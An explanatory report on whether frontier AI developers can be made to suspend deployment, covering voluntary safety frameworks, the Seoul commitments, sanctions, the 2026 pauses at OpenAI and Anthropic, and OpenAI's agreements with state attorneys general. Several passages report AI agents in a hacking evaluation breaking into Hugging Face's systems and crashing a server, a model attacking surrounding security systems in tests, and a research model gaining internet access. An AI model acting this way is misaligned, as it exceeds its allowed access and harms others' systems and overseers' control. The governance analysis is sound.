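# Can an AI developer be forced to suspend deployment? Sanctions under voluntary safety frameworks

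## What a safety framework promises and what would make it enforceable

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies, known as safety frameworks, that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. In most of these policies, the company promises to hold back or withdraw a model when its protections are inadequate for its risks. A safety framework alone gives nobody outside the company the power to enforce that promise. Governments can get that power from other laws. In June 2026, an export-control order from the US government led the developer Anthropic to take two models offline, but the government cited national security, not a breach of Anthropic's framework.

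METR, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluations, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. The policies cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Nine of the twelve contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. Deployment means making a model available for use by the public, selected customers or the developer's own staff.

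A company can also rewrite its policy. METR's December 2025 comparison uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, while METR's index, *Published company policies*, lists version 3.1. Anyone who wants to hold a developer to its framework must first establish which version was in force.

### How an if-then commitment works

Most frameworks centre on a conditional promise. The Carnegie Endowment's primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and will delay deployment or development until they are.

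The primer gives the example of a would-be attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise in weapons. A model crosses the threshold if its advice could give this person a substantial chance, for instance above 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The developer must then reliably prevent determined users from getting this advice from the deployed model. It must also store the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them.

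Now suppose that testers find the capability and the storage is secure, but the company's red team, whose job is to attack its safeguards, keeps finding phrasings that get past the model's training to refuse. Under the commitment, the company keeps working on the safeguards and does not release the model until the red team fails. If it could not secure the weights either, it should not store the model, which in practice probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

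These commitments apply only if a model reaches a specified capability threshold, which is hard to establish. The most direct experiment would have novices build and release real weapons with a model's help, so nobody can run it. Developers mostly use far easier tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry, and reason that a model that does badly on them could not give a novice that help. A good score is weaker evidence that a model could, so some frameworks call for action while the model is still some way below the threshold. This makes the commitment harder for an outsider to enforce, because an allegation of breach becomes a dispute about what a test result means, and the company usually chose the test, ran it and holds the data.

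Developers have acted on these commitments voluntarily. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) says that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind applied stronger protections to new models when they could not rule out, from their own pre-release testing, that people might misuse the models to help create biological weapons. Anthropic has gone further with its Mythos model, tightly limiting access because of cybersecurity fears, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Enforcement matters when a company gets a bad result and decides to go ahead anyway.

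### The Seoul commitments

In July 2023, three years before the White House accord of September 2026, seven companies agreed to a list of voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. The companies promised to red-team their models, but Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the list did not explain how the findings would affect the decision to release a model. They also thought it unclear how much force such promises would have without legislation.

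The Frontier AI Safety Commitments covered release decisions, which had been a gap until then. The British and South Korean governments announced them at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu.ai, and by METR's count four more had joined by the end of 2025. Under the full text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory undertakes to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable and to explain how it will keep its models below them. In the extreme, if it cannot keep them below the thresholds, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

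The text sets out no penalty or other consequence for a signatory that breaks this promise, and it names no body that could find a company in breach. Under the heading of accountability, the companies agree to maintain internal governance arrangements and to staff and resource them. Under transparency, they agree to publish how they are carrying out the commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They also agree to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public take part in checking their adherence. The companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and they may change their approach as long as they publish the change and their reasons. Under the commitments, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached the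 thresholds, which would help an outside enforcer if a law created one.

The Carnegie Endowment primer, which supports the approach, treats voluntary promises as a first stage. Companies experiment, qualified auditors emerge, and after perhaps two years lawmakers can start turning the parts that work into regulation. The primer argues for regulation because voluntary promises are unlikely to stop companies racing towards a large commercial opportunity. It also suggests that early commitments include an escape clause, which would let a developer drop them if a competitor that observes no such limits is close to building something more capable. This is sensible for a company acting alone, but it makes the commitments nearly useless as a restraint on the industry, because developers could drop them when competition is fiercest and restraint matters most.

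Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently, doing best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. There is very little evidence on whether developers comply with the safety frameworks themselves. The next edition of the same report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found few outside assessments of compliance and no standardised external audits.

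### Promises, duties, penalties and orders to stop

People who ask whether a framework is enforceable may be thinking of a promise, a legal duty, a penalty or an order to stop. The companies made a promise at Seoul, and a company that breaks it may suffer only embarrassment. A legal duty makes the breach unlawful. California's Senate Bill 53, in a passage that METR quotes, obliges large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. A penalty, most often a fine, punishes a developer for having broken the duty. An order to stop bars the developer from continuing to supply the model. These do not always occur together. A legislature may create a duty and attach only a fine to it, and a government may be able to stop the supply of a model whose developer has broken no promise.

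Suppose a developer releases a model without the protections its framework requires. A state sues, and a court eventually fines the developer $1 million. If the model brings in $5 million a day, the fine equals less than five hours of revenue. The model also stays available during the lawsuit and after the developer pays, so someone could still use it to get help with a weapon. A much larger fine, or one that grew daily, might well have deterred the release. But a fine leaves the decision with the developer, which can keep the model available if it expects to earn more than it pays.

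An order to stop can be a suspension, which makes a model unavailable until the developer meets stated conditions, or a recall, which takes back a product already on the market. The difference is clear for cars, since stopping sales doesn't remove the cars already on the road. The two are nearly the same for an AI model that runs on its developer's own computers, because customers have no copy to return. Fines, suspensions and recalls are binding sanctions if someone other than the developer can impose them and the developer cannot lawfully ignore them.

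### Five questions for any sanction

Whether an arrangement can force a suspension depends on the answers to five questions. The same questions apply to company policies, state settlements with developers, European regulations and nuclear operating licences.

1. What triggers the sanction? It might be an accident, a test result, a false statement or a missed deadline. The frameworks deal with harms too large to wait for, so a sanction that only actual harm can trigger comes too late.
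2. Who decides that there has been a breach? That person or body needs to see the test results and be able to interpret them. If only the developer can, it is judge in its own case.
3. What can they impose? The power to fine does not bring with it the power to halt.
4. How can the developer contest it or earn a restart? The letter that ordered Anthropic to restrict two models in June 2026 gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A company can hardly fix a fault that nobody has described to it.
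5. Has anyone used it? An untried power tells a developer little about what the enforcer would do.

Under the Seoul commitments, the trigger for halting deployment is a risk that no available protection can keep below the threshold. The company that wants to release the model decides whether it poses such a risk, and the commitments include no sanctions.

### What a suspension can reach

A suspension works best on a hosted model, which customers reach over the internet and which runs on computers the developer controls, because the developer can switch it off. Anthropic received the June 2026 directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The directive barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and to be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. ABC News reported that evening that they were offline. Switching a hosted model back on is no harder.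 *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that access would begin to return on 1 July, nineteen days after the order.

None of this works once a developer has published a model's weights. Anyone can then download the weights and run the model themselves, and as Bengio and colleagues explain, there is no way to roll back all the copies. Hosting platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which hinders casual users, but a determined user can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The developer also can't make people install a safer version. An order against a published model can do little more than stop the developer and the large platforms from distributing it further, so the only effective sanction for such models is one that comes before release.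 Theft has the same effect as publication, although there was no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025.

Published weights also limit what suspending a hosted model achieves. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best downloadable models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, a capability that a regulator takes off the market may be free to download within a year. The suspension gives people time to prepare, which can be valuable, but the capability will probably become available anyway.

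A developer that has suspended a model for its customers may still have staff using it every day, and some of the dangers do not depend on customers. METR points out that merely possessing a model with hazardous capabilities is a risk if its weights are vulnerable to theft. Many frameworks also list AI that automates AI research as a threat, and a company would do that work in-house. Senate Bill 53 covers some internal use, since a developer's framework must describe how it reviews its safeguards before it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The June 2026 directive also applied to foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff, but by Anthropic's account, American employees could have gone on using both models.

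Customers notice at once when a company withdraws a public model, but nobody outside the company would notice if its staff kept using it. To find out, an enforcer would need the company's usage records or an employee willing to talk. Governments are far from having that kind of access. Bengio and colleagues found that policymakers have limited access to information even about how developers test and monitor their models.

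## What the companies' own frameworks say about stopping

Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Both companies have since rewritten the passages on when they will stop. OpenAI still commits to halting development of a model that crosses its highest threshold until it has worked out adequate protections. Anthropic had a similar pledge until February 2026, when it replaced it with promises that depend on what its rivals are doing. At both companies, the chief executive has most of the say over when to stop.

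### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A High model makes an existing danger significantly worse, for instance by giving a novice real help making a known biological weapon. A Critical model creates an unprecedented danger, such as helping an expert develop a new biological agent comparable to the most dangerous known ones. OpenAI counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

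OpenAI promises not to release a model it rates High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The 2025 text doesn't list any safeguards for that level. In all three risk categories, it requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified what safeguards would be sufficient. This is a clear rule for stopping, but OpenAI can end the halt itself because it both writes and approves the specification.

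OpenAI's earlier position was easier to check. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". The 2025 revision removed the low and medium levels, which OpenAI said had played no part in how it ran the process. The change may matter little if the safeguards do reduce the risk. But a published rating above medium would have shown that a release broke the old rule, whereas people can argue indefinitely about whether a safeguard sufficiently minimises a risk.

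Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a specific rule for withdrawing a model that people are already using. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it commits to checking the information and reviewing whether the safeguards are sufficient. Its internal advisers can use an urgent procedure to consider fast-moving risks. Holding OpenAI to its framework after a release would require arguing that its promise not to deploy without safeguards continues for as long as the model is available. This is a natural reading, but OpenAI has not stated it in writing.

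### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt

Under an earlier edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy or store a model only if the model was far enough below the capability thresholds, or if the company had put the required safeguards in place and tested the model again. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the original 2023 policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if adequate protections were not ready before the next level. The earlier versions warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones, but the pledge was easy to read as unconditional, and many readers took it that way.

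Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 24 February 2026, and explains why in the introduction to version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The company argues that the danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do. If one of them pauses to build protections while the others carry on without any, the least careful companies set the pace, and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The world might end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

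Anthropic's policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The separation makes little difference for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, because Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections and expects them to meet the recommended standard.

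The gap between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it plans to do itself is much wider for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that the model does not make any user, even one backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the developer's chief executive. Anthropic's own plans are for ambitious security research, central logs of all critical development work, systematic tests of how its models behave, and attacks on its own safeguards. Anthropic could do all of this and still have a model that falls short of its recommendation, because the recommendation describes a result rather than a set of activities.

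Two promises to delay survive in an appendix. Both concern a "highly capable" model, and both depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
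- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does.

Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all a few months from a highly capable model, and only one of the rivals can show that its risks are contained. Anthropic's promise for when it has a lead does not apply, because it has no lead. Its promise to match competitors' protections does not apply either, because that requires every competitor to have strong ones. Anthropic may therefore go ahead because of a single careless competitor. It rewrote the policy because it expected careless competitors, so its promises leave out a case it thought likely.

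"Highly capable" is also a demanding test. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The test is also met if two years' worth of AI progress has arrived in one, plausibly because of automated research, and progress looks set to accelerate further. In July 2026 Anthropic added that it would not count the threshold as crossed if progress were steady or slowing, even if it were dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. A model that could help design new biological weapons but could not do AI research at this level would trigger neither promise.

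Like any company, Anthropic can always pause its own work when nothing obliges it to, and it needs no policy to do so. It revised its policy in April to make this clearer after readers questioned the February text, according to its log of changes (Anthropic, 2026). In the current version, Anthropic goes slightly further and says it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases that the appendix doesn't cover.

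The rewrite drew immediate criticism. TIME reported the same day that Anthropic had dropped the central pledge of its safety policy, and a newsletter essay, *The Voluntary Brake*, argues against the change at more length. The essay accepts that a cautious company can take itself out of the race without slowing anyone else, but objects that competition makes a stop negotiable if only the company controls it. The Carnegie primer's escape clause has the same weakness. The essay concludes that final authority over stopping must rest with someone who does not gain from going ahead, as it does for new aircraft and nuclear reactors. It concedes that fixed thresholds may be too brittle for models whose abilities emerge unevenly, and that outside regulators may not yet be competent enough to hold that authority.

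The two sides are closer than the argument over the pledge suggests. Anthropic writes that third parties should probably decide which developers have to make a safety argument and whether the argument is good enough. The collective-action problem is a good reason to give third parties that role, but a weaker reason to give up the pledge before any rival had forced the decision. The old policy was also close to imposing real requirements. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It did not give this as a reason for the change.

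### Relaxing safeguards because a rival has

OpenAI kept its promise to halt, but it may reduce the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards in the same area. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the reduction does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

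These conditions limit the damage less than they appear to. If a rival released a model that helped novices make weapons and had no protections, OpenAI could drop to any level of protection better than none, provided it judged that the overall risk would hardly change. That judgement would be easy to reach once the same help was available elsewhere. The most useful condition is the public acknowledgement, because it would give outsiders a dated decision to dispute.

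OpenAI can also take rivals into account without invoking this clause. When its advisers assess the safeguards for any release, they consider the baseline risk from other companies' models, including any public evidence of those models' safeguards. A competitor's weak safeguards can therefore influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI having to announce that it has lowered its own standards.

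Anthropic has stricter internal rules for decisions to go ahead largely because other companies' models pose the risk anyway. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the company's directors, must both approve the risk report behind the decision. If Anthropic judges the industry's absolute risk to be high, the report must also compare Anthropic's protections with its competitors' and describe what the company has done to push for regulation.

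### Who decides, and who may change the rules

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks". Company leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them, and OpenAI says the group has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. The framework has no formal procedure for exceptions, but the chief executive's power to accept residual risk makes one largely unnecessary.

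Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, together approve each risk report and the deployment or development plans that follow from it. The board and the trust learn of the decision afterwards, except where the case depends on rivals' risks. The officer also interprets the policy, and a generous interpretation could have the same effect as an exception.

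Outside reviewers have a small role in Anthropic's process and cannot delay deployment. The company must commission a full review when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request a review in other cases, and it approves the choice of reviewers. A reviewing organisation may have no financial stake in Anthropic and can publish anything except confidential details. Anthropic sends it the report within a week of sending it to the board and asks for comments within 30 days, so the model may well be in use before any criticism appears.

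Changing the policy itself takes more people. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect, so it could remove a restriction and act on the change the same day. At OpenAI, the advisory group recommends amendments, which then go through the standard decision-making process. Unless the board steps in, the same person therefore makes the final decision on both releases and the rules that govern them.

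### What follows a breach

Both companies promise to investigate reports that they have broken their own rules, and to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if the reports prove correct. Neither says what that action might be, and neither framework requires the company to withdraw a model that it released in breach of the rules.

Anthropic has more ways of finding breaches. Staff can report them anonymously, and to an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board receives quarterly updates and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, which the company "may" also disclose to the public. At least 200 employees see each risk report without redactions, so many people could notice if the public version were misleading. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures.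 This review could confirm that the right people signed a report on time, but it doesn't cover whether the report was correct.

Anthropic has published one account of its failures to comply with its own safety policy. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late and had replaced some of the specified test tasks without updating the policy. Some tests had not used basic methods for getting the best performance out of a model, which can make a model look less capable than it is. Tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy called for. None of these lapses involved releasing a model without the required safeguards, and many companies would have kept quiet about them. Anthropic judged that the risk was minimal in every case, and its explanations are plausible. But it was judging breaches of a policy it had written itself,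 and it then loosened that policy by extending the interval between tests from three months to six and replacing the fixed margin with informal estimates.

Some statutes now punish a developer for breaking its published framework, so it matters which document counts. OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework, separate from its voluntary policy, for the risks covered by California's frontier AI law and the EU AI Act. Anthropic also handles requirements such as California's in separate compliance frameworks. A promise to halt in a voluntary policy may therefore not appear in the document that a prosecutor could enforce.

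### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's promise to halt was first seriously tested in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI agents running a hacking evaluation compromised Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then gradually let work resume. A different model was responsible for the compromise, but on 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, its next major release, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

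On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for getting results, on the company's latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned run. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI posted on 1 September, reported that this run had restarted on 28 August. In the same post, the company declared that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

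Of these steps, the pause on Astra work below the new security standard is the one the framework most plausibly required, and OpenAI presented it as a response to the framework. The two-week pause was discretionary, because it followed an accident and no clause in the framework makes an accident a reason to stop. The delay to the largest run was also discretionary. OpenAI wanted more evidence that its models were behaving as intended, and it described the delay as part of an approach that went beyond the framework.

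Whether OpenAI kept its promise to "halt further development" is harder to settle. Smaller-scale training and testing continued throughout August under tighter controls. On a reading favourable to OpenAI, the promise applied only once Astra had reached the Critical level, and the company had its safeguards ready by the time it made that finding. On a stricter reading, the company should have stopped all development of Astra as soon as the model reached that level, regardless of when OpenAI said so. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but on 18 August it still described the revision as future work. On 1 September it set out in general terms what safeguards for such a model must achieve, in the same post that declared Astra's safeguards sufficient.

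Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempts to get past its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56 percent of the time without production safeguards, while Astra never did. Other protections back up the refusals. But the framework set no figure in advance for how good the safeguards had to be, so an outsider cannot prove either a breach or compliance.

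The most precise stopping rule OpenAI described that summer was in its 18 August post, not its framework. If its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary during training or testing, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. Unless they establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI has no comparable rule for withdrawing a model from customers.

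A second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. The 2025 framework did not require this pause either. During the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still writing the framework that would make this a rule.

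OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, and on 30 November Anthropic announced a delay to its next training run. OpenAI's framework requires it to hold a model back only when the safeguards are inadequate for the risk. Anthropic's policy requires a delay only in the two situations that depend on competitors, and leaves the company free to delay at any other time.

If all the leading companies paused together, that would address Anthropic's worry about stopping alone. At a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of coordinating a pause with rivals, though agreement looked hard to reach, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). An agreement among competitors to slow down also raises antitrust questions.

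### What comparing documents can miss

Researchers who compare frameworks, as METR does, work mostly from published text. The text shows them whether a promise exists, how precise it is and who can change it, but not how the company will behave. Anyone who had graded the two stopping clauses in July 2026 would surely have put OpenAI's above Anthropic's, because OpenAI still promised to halt at its highest threshold. Two months later, OpenAI had released a model above that threshold and had also made pauses its framework didn't require, neither of which the grade would have predicted.

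Compliance is even harder to see from outside. Anthropic's late tests in 2024 became public because Anthropic chose to disclose them. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, and its employees can ask for a summary of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. But it does not specifically promise to publish the recommendations themselves, so the public might never find out if the chief executive overruled the group and released a model.

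## OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general

OpenAI had to make a series of promises before the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object to its change of corporate form in October 2025. One promise gives a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent the authority to halt the release of a model, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. Only the committee can use this authority. The agreements do not let either attorney general halt a model, though either could go to court to protect the committee's authority.

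### Why OpenAI needed the states

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It later ran its business through a for-profit company that the nonprofit controlled, and in 2024 it planned to end that control. A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, and an attorney general can ask a court to block a deal that would divert those assets. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets or do business in the state, wherever they are incorporated.

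Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review in October 2024. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI, it proposed a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) that the nonprofit would still control. Several young people who had used ChatGPT died during the review. In September 2025 the two attorneys general warned OpenAI's board that its charitable mission mandated safe deployment, which would be "required and enforced by our respective offices", as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025).

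California Attorney General Bonta's office signed its *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on 27 October, and Delaware Attorney General Jennings announced her Statement of No Objection the next day. The two sets of terms are largely the same. Through a special class of shares, the nonprofit alone appoints the new company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security issues, those directors may consider only the mission, not investors' financial interests. In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett described it as unusual for a nonprofit with a minority stake to oversee the company.

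### What the committee can stop

The Safety and Security Committee became an independent committee of OpenAI's board in September 2024. OpenAI named four members: Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel.

Under the California memorandum, the committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so on its own judgement, even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". Delaware's terms are almost identical. Both agreements go further than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which the chief executive normally decides. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview carried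 by Fortune (2025), that the committee's remit covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues" and not only existential ones. On that reading, a chatbot that damages its users' mental health could qualify.

The committee's power to withdraw a model already in use is less clear. "Halting the release" most naturally means blocking a launch. But a halt is only the most severe of the measures the committee may require, and the committee oversees both development and deployment, so it could reasonably claim the power to withdraw a model or pause its training.

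The memorandum also requires a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must send the contract to California's attorney general but has not published it, so outsiders can't tell which actions need approval or what happens if the company doesn't seek it.

Neither the memorandum nor Delaware's announcement specifies who appoints the committee's members. Delaware boards ordinarily choose their own committees, so the nonprofit's board presumably appoints them. The only restriction in the memorandum concerns the chair, who must sit on the nonprofit's board and "will not be a director on the PBC Board" (the board of the public benefit corporation). The memorandum named Kolter as the first chair but did not guarantee him a term. If the committee blocked a lucrative release, the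 nonprofit's board could apparently replace the members who voted to block it.

### If the company released a model anyway

If the committee orders OpenAI to hold a model back and the company releases it anyway, the nonprofit could act first, by suing the company for breach of contract or removing its directors. But nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be suing a company they help run or removing themselves.

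If the nonprofit did nothing, California's attorney general could sue. Under the memorandum, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI has consented to that court's jurisdiction. The memorandum specifies no fine or other remedy, so the attorney general would have to seek one under general law. The most useful would be an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Anyone who disobeys an injunction risks punishment for contempt, so a lawsuit could lead to a binding suspension.

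The company that releases the models is not a party to the memorandum, which is between the attorney general and the nonprofit. A court would therefore probably order the nonprofit to enforce the committee's decision, either through the contract or through its power over the company's directors. Judges can issue temporary orders within days in urgent cases, but this case would involve an untested agreement and an unpublished contract.

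Either attorney general could also rely on charity law. The nonprofit's directors owe duties of loyalty and care under Delaware law, and the memorandum reserves all of California's existing rights. A claim that the directors had let the company override the committee would fit charity law well. In Delaware, such a case would normally go to the Court of Chancery, which hears disputes about directors' duties and can order directors to act. These powers existed before October 2025, but the agreements make them easier to use because an attorney general can now point to a specific promise instead of arguing from a broad mission.

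The memorandum doesn't clearly prevent OpenAI from weakening or abolishing the committee. OpenAI promised that the committee would keep its authority, but the same paragraph requires the nonprofit to give California "advance notice" of any material change to that authority, which implies that changes are possible. The paragraph gives the attorney general no veto and sets no minimum notice period, whereas some other changes, such as a change in who controls the company, require at least 21 days' notice. An attorney general who objected to weakening the committee would have to sue, and OpenAI could reply that it had given the notice it promised. The attorney general would have the better argument if the change eliminated the committee's power to order a halt. OpenAI can't cancel the memorandum alone, since both parties must consent in writing to end it.

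California agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring on condition that the information OpenAI had provided was accurate and complete. If it was not, the attorney general could try to reopen the whole restructuring. But the states had far more leverage before the deal closed, and the threat to reopen it has become less credible with time. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, and a court would hesitate to unwind a transaction on which so many investors had since relied.

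Nobody else has an obvious right to enforce these terms. The memorandum applies only to its two parties, and the attorneys general act for the public. Elon Musk, a co-founder who put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, sued over its turn towards profit. The judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The case shows how hard it is for a private plaintiff to hold OpenAI to its founding purpose, but it was not about the committee, so it does not settle who could defend the committee in court.

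### If the committee approves a dangerous model

The attorneys general can do much less if the committee allows the release of a dangerous model. The memorandum gives the attorney general no power to order a suspension, set a safety standard or review a release. OpenAI's senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and OpenAI must give it timely information about its operations. OpenAI does not have to hand over test results or report that it has ignored the committee. The attorney general may hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review major corporate changes, such as a transfer of control.

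That leaves a suit claiming that directors breached their duties by approving the release. Courts rarely overrule directors who informed themselves and acted in good faith, and a committee that had read the safety tests and accepted the company's reasoning would usually meet that standard. But because directors may consider only the mission, an attorney general could also challenge their motive. If internal messages showed that directors had approved a release because a delay would cost too much revenue, that motive would be a breach, and the attorney general would not need to prove that the model was unsafe.

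### The committee's record

The committee has used its influence at least twice. Kolter testified in May 2026, during Musk's lawsuit, that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that requests for more information had delayed other releases and that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers who opposed the restructuring, accepts this as evidence that OpenAI is honouring the halt provision. But the dates of the delays and the reasons for them are not public, so they may have come before the agreements. The committee has also not yet faced a refusal, so it is unclear what would happen if the company refused.

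There is no public sign that the committee ordered any of OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI (2026) said that the committee was overseeing its review and receiving regular briefings on new controls that slowed research, but did not attribute any halt to the committee. The committee does not appear in OpenAI's August post on the training pause, its announcement that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, or the safety overview that accompanied the release. The committee may well have reviewed Astra, the first model OpenAI had rated Critical, in private, but the public does not know whether it approved the model, asked for changes or raised objections.

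It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the events of the weeks before the break-in. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the hacking evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed cyber evaluations three days later. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. If they have none, the nonprofit could fix that itself, because the memorandum obliges the company to supply the people and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

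### Can a company's own directors restrain it?

Critics doubt that a committee of OpenAI directors will block OpenAI's releases. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain counted ten directors on the nonprofit's board, all but Kolter also on the company's board. If the committee still has its original four members, three of them sit on both boards. Six of the ten directors also have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo's company, for example, runs Poe, a chatbot platform that is a major OpenAI customer.

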